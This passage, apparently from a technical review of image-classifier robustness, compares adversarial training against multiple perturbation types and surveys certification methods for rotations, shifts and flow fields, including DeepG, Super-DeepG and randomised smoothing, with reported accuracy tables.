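Here $M$ is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the correct label. The penalty is zero inside the bound and grows steadily outside it. The attack adjusts $\lambda$ until it finds an image within the bound that fools the classifier. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses a faster version of this attack to generate its training images.

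The network that computes $\phi$ can be the classifier under attack or a separate network. If it is the classifier, the set of allowed images changes during training, so the same ε defines different threat models for different classifiers.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five attacks: L-infinity noise, L2 noise, stAdv, recolouring and changes to the JPEG-compressed form of the image. Union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all five attacks, was 0.5% after training on L-infinity noise, 12.3% after training on L2 noise and 32.5% after PAT, although PAT had trained on none of the five. The PAT network therefore classified at least 32.5% of images correctly under stAdv.

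That is a real gain over noise training, but at least one attack still succeeds on two-thirds of the images. The LPIPS-bounded attack itself is far stronger. It reduced the most robust network in the study to 2.4% accuracy and fooled it on images that neither L2 noise nor stAdv could break.

### Attacks that arrive one at a time

A deployed model may face a warp that its trainers hadn't planned for. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues study this case by training a network against L2 noise, then fine-tuning it for ten epochs on each new attack as it appears: a bounded version of stAdv, L-infinity noise, and recolouring.

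Fine-tuning a network on only the newest attack makes it lose robustness to earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on warps raised accuracy under stAdv from 2.1% to 54.5% but lowered accuracy under L2 noise from 69.7% to 45.5%. Fine-tuning that network on L-infinity noise then cut its accuracy under stAdv to 11.2%.

To limit the forgetting, Dai and colleagues penalise the largest distance that an attack can move the network's raw scores $h$:

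$$\max_{x'\in C(x)}\|h(x')-h(x)\|_2,$$

where $C(x)$ is the set of images the current attack allows. They prove that the gap between a network's losses under two attacks is at most proportional to the sum of these distances for both attacks, plus a term that shrinks with more data. With the penalty, the first network already withstood stAdv on 48.2% of images, before it had seen a warp. After fine-tuning on warps and then on L-infinity noise, its accuracy under stAdv was 47.3%.

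They also compared this sequence with training from scratch on all four attacks. In the sequence below, the trainer keeps sampling the old attacks while learning the new one, with a higher probability for those that cause more errors.

| Training on four attacks, CIFAR-10 | Untouched | Average | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Max" from scratch | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 |
| "Avg" from scratch | 87.8% | 54.5% | 30.4% | 51.6 |
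| One random attack per batch | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 |
| One attack after another, with the penalty | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 |

"Max" still gives the best union accuracy, but it takes about seven times as long as training on L2 noise alone, which takes 8.7 hours. The sequence comes within 2.5 points of "Max" in less than half the time. Its lead in average accuracy did not hold on CIFAR-100 or a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where training from scratch did better.

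The loss from covering four attacks is larger than the one Tramèr and Boneh found for two. A network trained only on L-infinity noise of 8/255 scored 51.0% against that noise, nearly 14 points above the 37.4% for "max". The two losses aren't directly comparable, because this noise is twice as strong as Tramèr and Boneh's and there are more attacks. Dai and colleagues tested networks trained on a single noise attack, with or without a penalty, against twelve attacks that included an elastic warp. None kept more than 8.4% union accuracy.

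None of the twelve is a grid of rotations and shifts. The newest measurements of noise combined with such a grid seem to be the 2022 TRADES experiments by Rowe and colleagues.

### Why some papers report a cost and others a gain

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Tramèr and Boneh report a loss because they compare their joint networks with a separate specialist for each attack. Compared with the noise specialist alone, their "max" network gains 57 points of union accuracy on CIFAR-10 and one point on untouched images. Laidlaw and colleagues also use noise-trained networks as the baseline for PAT, while Sun and colleagues measure gains from an ordinary network, which almost any training improves. Comparisons with specialists show how much accuracy a joint network loses by covering several attacks, but a defender who has only a noise-trained network needs a comparison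 with that network to decide whether to retrain it.

The size of the warps also matters. In Zhang and Wang's tests, noise training alone raised accuracy under 0.3-pixel flow fields from 0.1% to 45.6%. The pixel changes from warps that small overlap with those the noise budget allows. Under rotations of 30 degrees and shifts of 3 pixels, Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 network trained only on noise was just three percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network.

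Training on pixel noise stops protecting against flow fields as they grow. Networks trained on L-infinity noise had 6.3% accuracy when Dai and colleagues tested them against flow fields with a bound of 0.05. They cite Xiao and colleagues for the 0.05, but in stAdv that number is the weight of the smoothness penalty. If the bound uses −1-to-1 coordinates, it allows shifts of 0.8 pixel, more than twice Zhang and Wang's limit. The low accuracy also supports the suspicion that the stAdv results of Xiao and colleagues on noise-trained networks understate what a direct attack can do.

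A weak test attack can hide a loss of accuracy. Zhang and Wang's one-step network lost 11 points when the noise attack took more steps, and Sun and colleagues measured their affine scores with gradient steps that miss most of the damaging rotations. Tramèr and Boneh used an exhaustive search for the spatial attack and many restarts for the noise, so their loss of five to eight points is more trustworthy, at least for their two datasets and an attacker limited to one kind of attack per image.

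## Can stability under warps be proven?

A certificate is a proof that, for one image, no transformation in a stated set changes the classifier's prediction. Unlike accuracy under attack, it doesn't depend on how well an attack finds errors. Researchers can now compute certificates for rotations, shifts and small flow fields on small images. For full-size photographs, the available guarantees hold only with high probability.

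Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right and for which a certificate exists. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certifiable networks, describes it as a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. If a method certifies 60% of images and 75% survive the best known attack, robust accuracy is between 60% and 75%. The 15% that survive the attack but have no certificate are undecided, since a failed proof doesn't mean that a fooling transformation exists.

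### Why a grid is not a proof

An attacker can choose any angle between two points of a search grid, so enumeration proves robustness only if the transformations produce a finite number of different images. Nearest-neighbour interpolation meets this condition because it copies whole pixels. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) cites an earlier method that used this fact to certify ImageNet photographs for rotations of up to 2 degrees, at 714 seconds per image. Bilinear interpolation produces a different image for practically every angle.

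The pixel values also don't depend on the rotation angle in a simple way. As the image turns, each pixel's source point moves along an arc, and the interpolation formula changes whenever the arc enters a new square between pixels. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a handwritten digit. One pixel's value falls only from 0.98 to 0.92 between 0.1 and 0.4 radians (6 and 23 degrees), then drops to 0.44 by 0.7 radians (40 degrees).

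### Enclosing every rotated image

Bound propagation starts by computing a region that contains every image the attacker could produce. A program called a verifier then passes that region through the network, layer by layer, to obtain limits on the final scores. If the correct label has the highest score everywhere within those limits, the image is certified.

The simplest region gives each pixel its own interval, from the lowest to the highest value it can take. This ignores how pixels change together. Suppose two pixels brighten identically from 0 to 1 as the angle grows, and the network subtracts one from the other. The true difference is always zero, but the intervals allow anything from −1 to 1.

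Balunović and colleagues keep the link by enclosing each pixel between two straight lines in the angle. When the network subtracts one pixel from another, the slopes can cancel. Their program, DeepG, finds each lower line in three steps:

1. It samples some angles and fits the closest line that stays below the pixel's value at all of them. For the pixel above, this line is $1.07 - 0.90\varphi$, with the angle φ in radians. It isn't a valid bound yet: at φ = 0 it gives 1.07, and no pixel value exceeds 1.
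2. It computes how far the line can rise above the true value at any angle in the range. A limit on how fast the pixel can change covers the angles between samples, and the program keeps cutting up the part of the range with the worst possible violation. Here the result is 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
3. It lowers the line by both amounts, to $0.97 - 0.90\varphi$, which holds at every angle in the range.

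DeepG treats rotation and interpolation as one function, because bounding each arithmetic operation separately loses precision at each step. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, DeepG certified 90% of images, compared with 14% when each operation was bounded separately.

Balunović and colleagues also attacked their networks with 100 random transformations per image, so the proofs and the attacks cover the same ranges and models. The networks were small, convolutional, and trained on both PGD noise and random transformations. The percentages are out of the images that each network classified correctly before any transformation.

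| Dataset and allowed transformations | Attack succeeds | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30 degrees | 0.0% | 87.8% | 12.2% |
| MNIST, shifts up to 2 pixels | 1.0% | 77.0% | 22.0% |
| MNIST, scaling, rotation up to 5 degrees, contrast and brightness | 0.0% | 34.0% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10 degrees | 10.8% | 87.8% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2 degrees, shearing up to 2% | 5.6% | 54.2% | 40.2% |

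For rotations on CIFAR-10, the proven lower bound on the network's accuracy is close to the upper bound found by attack. The network classifies 71.2% of test images correctly without rotation, and between 62.5% and 63.5% under the worst rotation. When several transformation parameters vary at once, the share of images that are neither proven stable nor successfully attacked grows, even though each parameter's range is much smaller.

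Training against pixel noise made these proofs easier. On MNIST with shifts of up to 2 pixels, DeepG certified 20.2% of images after PGD training alone, 46.5% after training on random shifts alone, and 77.0% after both. The gap between the two lines affects the network like pixel noise, so a network that tolerates noise is easier to certify with loose bounds.

Larger networks took much longer. For a residual network with 312,000 neurons and 83.8% clean accuracy, the verifier certified 91.1% of images for rotations of up to 2 degrees and took 528 seconds per image.

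### Faster proofs in 2026

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) replaced DeepG's repeated searches with formulas that a GPU evaluates for all pixels at once. On the same MNIST network, with rotations of up to 30 degrees, the time per image fell from 211 seconds to 0.4. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, it fell from 2,390 seconds to 7.6. Some of the speedup comes from the hardware, since DeepG ran on a CPU.

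A faster verifier can also be more precise, because it can cut the range into smaller pieces and enclose each one more tightly. The new program, Super-DeepG, certified 86 of 100 MNIST digits with 6-degree pieces and 98 with 1-degree pieces. Those 98 were all the digits the network had classified correctly, so the undecided digits in the earlier MNIST rotation result were probably robust.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) tightens the enclosure by replacing each straight line with several connected segments. With 6-degree pieces, the method certified 91 digits but took 28.3 seconds per digit, compared with 1.1 seconds for Super-DeepG.

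Intervals can work if the network is trained for them. Cohen and colleagues tested an interval-based verifier on a CIFAR-10 network trained to suit it. The verifier split the 20-degree range into 100,000 pieces and certified 63.2% of the test images, while the network's clean accuracy was 80.5%. On a network trained only with noise and random transformations, it certified only 23%, compared with 65% for Super-DeepG.

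On TinyImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 18 of 100 images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network without geometric training. That seems to be about the current limit of deterministic proofs for rotation.

Certifying several parameters together still takes a lot of computation. For MNIST shifts of up to one pixel, Super-DeepG used 100 boxes per digit, each 0.2 pixel wide, and took 1.3 seconds. The attack range of Engstrom and colleagues, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels, would need 54,000 boxes at 0.2 pixel and 1 degree. That would take about 12 minutes per digit, even if a three-parameter box took no longer than a two-parameter one. No one seems to have published a certificate for that full range.

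Other recent work covers more transformations. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) handles changes of camera viewpoint, and *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) handles control systems that act on images in which several objects may each be transformed. Super-DeepG was built with runway detection in mind, but so far it handles only classifiers.

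### Certificates for flow fields

A flow field has thousands of parameters, while a rotation plus a translation has three, yet pixel bounds are easier to compute for the flow field. Each pixel moves independently, so its possible values depend only on the small area its source point can reach. In *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020) prove that the lowest and highest values always lie on the boundary of that area or of an interpolation square inside it, so a program has to check only a few candidate points. On grey images the resulting bounds are exact, meaning that every image within them comes from some allowed flow field.

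The difficulty is that the box is large, and many images in it come from ragged warps. Ruoss and colleagues therefore add a smoothness limit γ, the most by which the displacements of two neighbouring pixels may differ in either direction. Their worked example has two neighbouring pixels, $x_0$ between 0 and 0.25 and $x_1$ between 0.25 and 0.75, and the correct label wins if

$$x_1 - x_0 - 0.125 > 0.$$

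With intervals alone, the lowest possible value is 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.125 = −0.125, so the proof fails. Linear bounds limit each pixel's value in terms of its horizontal displacement, $v$ for $x_0$ and $w$ for $x_1$, both between −0.5 and 0.5. The left side is then at least $0.25 + 0.5w - 0.25v$, which can still reach −0.125 when the pixels move in opposite directions. If $v$ and $w$ may differ by at most γ = 0.25, the lowest value is 0.0625, and the proof succeeds.

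On a noise-trained MNIST network with displacements of up to 0.4 pixel, the smoothness limit raised the certified share from 6% to 40% at γ = 0.1 and to 77% at γ = 0.001. The 77% figure covers very few warps, because at γ = 0.001 displacements on opposite sides of a 28-pixel image can differ by at most 0.027 pixel, so the attacker can do little more than shift the whole digit.

A slower, exact solver certified 89% of the same digits without any smoothness limit. It also scaled to a CIFAR-10 residual network with 108,000 neurons, certifying 87% at 0.4 pixel in 446 seconds per image. These rates probably include only images that the network classified correctly.

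Few images can be certified against warps as large as those in typical attacks. With displacement measured as in ADef, the exact solver certified 95% of MNIST digits at 0.3 pixel, 74% at 0.5, 33% at 0.7 and 13% at 0.9, on a network trained to be provably robust. ADef needed 1.1 to 1.2 pixels on average to fool undefended MNIST networks. Rotations are even harder to certify this way because they move the corners of an image by many pixels, and Ruoss and colleagues recommend specialised methods for them.

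### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a classifier that predicts by vote over many randomly altered copies of the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) adds random noise to the pixels of each copy and certifies 49% of ImageNet images against perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.5. The method treats the network as a black box, so the network's size hardly matters.

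Fischer and colleagues randomise the transformation instead. They rotate each copy by an angle drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the leading label gets at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and every other label at most $p_B$, the vote stays the same for every rotation up to

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a vote share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 30 degrees, a 90% to 10% vote gives a radius of 38 degrees, and a 60% to 40% vote gives 7.6 degrees.

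If an attacker first rotates the image by 20 degrees, the centre of the random angles shifts by 20 degrees but their spread stays the same. The proof uses the overlap between the original and shifted distributions, which is large enough that a 90% majority can't fall below 73%. The voting that Engstrom and colleagues used at test time is based on the same idea but has no such bound.

But the argument assumes that rotating an image twice equals rotating it once by the sum of the angles, and interpolation makes this false. Interpolation also affects translations. A half-pixel shift turns the row of pixels 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 0.5, 1, 1. Shifting it back gives 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, which differs from the original by 0.35 in the L2 norm.

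Fischer and colleagues treat this leftover difference as pixel noise. They estimate a bound $E$ on its L2 size and add a second layer of smoothing with pixel noise, so that the classifier ignores differences up to $E$. On CIFAR-10 they used $E$ = 0.55, slightly more than the usual L2 noise bound. A proof about rotations therefore requires robustness to noise, which they name as the main limit on their results. The proof also takes 750,000 network evaluations per CIFAR-10 image, because it uses 50 random rotations with 15,000 noisy copies each.

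### What is only probable

DeepG's certificates are deterministic, but smoothing certificates are probabilistic because they rely on vote shares estimated from samples. Fischer and colleagues accept a 1% chance of error per certificate. The error comes from unlucky sampling, so an attacker can't make it more likely by trying more angles.

Their bound on the interpolation error adds more uncertainty. In one version, they estimate it from the training images, so it should hold for about 99% of CIFAR-10 images. For ImageNet, finding the worst error over all angles took too much computation, so they used the largest error among ten sampled angles. They acknowledge that the guarantee then formally covers only random attacks, such as worst-of-10.

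Most certificates, including DeepG's, are also limited to untouched test images. A deployed system may receive an image that is already rotated, and it doesn't have the original. This doesn't matter for pixel noise, because the original is in the ball around the altered image, but turning a rotated image back doesn't restore the original.

Fischer and colleagues' strictest method computes limits on every original image that could have produced the received one. On MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10 degrees, the smoothed classifier labeled 82% correctly, and the method certified for 81% that the label matched the original's. For shifts of up to one pixel, the figures were 75% and 59%.

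In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) account for interpolation error by sampling angles across the whole range and computing a proven limit on how far any rotated image can be from the nearest sampled one. Pixel-noise smoothing then certifies a ball around each sampled image, and together the balls cover the rotations between the sampled angles. The limit is certain, so only the smoothing votes are still probabilistic. The method certified 30.4% of ImageNet images for rotations of up to 30 degrees. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to more complex transformations.

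Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*, smooth either a transformation's parameters or the whole displacement field. The field version certifies against any flow field, but only up to a limit on the L1 or L2 norm of all the displacements together. An L2 limit of one pixel would allow a single pixel to move by one pixel, but a whole 32×32 image to shift by only 1/32 of a pixel.

Their parameter version has much higher certified accuracy, partly because its definition avoids the interpolation problem. The guarantee covers changes to the angle made before the program interpolates the original image, so each copy is interpolated only once. But an attacker who submits a rotated image file has already interpolated it. Alfarra and colleagues say that their threat model is not directly comparable with those of DeepG, TSS and Fischer and colleagues.

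The table gives certified accuracy under rotation as a share of all test images. The Super-DeepG results are from 100 images per dataset. DeformRS uses a ResNet-18 for the two small datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and largest rotation | Super-DeepG (deterministic) | Fischer and colleagues | TSS | DeformRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 degrees | 98% | 90% | – | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 degrees | 65% | 37% | – | 91.8% |
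| CIFAR-10, 30 degrees | – | 22% | – | – |
| TinyImageNet, 5 degrees | 18% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, 10 degrees | – | 29% | – | 39% |
| ImageNet, 30 degrees | – | 16% | 30.4% | – |

Measured accuracies for the same range of rotation are much higher than certified ones. After worst-of-10 training, the networks of Engstrom and colleagues were 71.2% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet under a grid that combined rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts. Their accuracy under rotations alone would be at least as high, but the certified figures for rotations alone are 22% and 30.4%. Part of the gap comes from lower accuracy on clean images. In one of Fischer and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the underlying classifier, trained to tolerate pixel noise, was right on only 56% of unaltered images.
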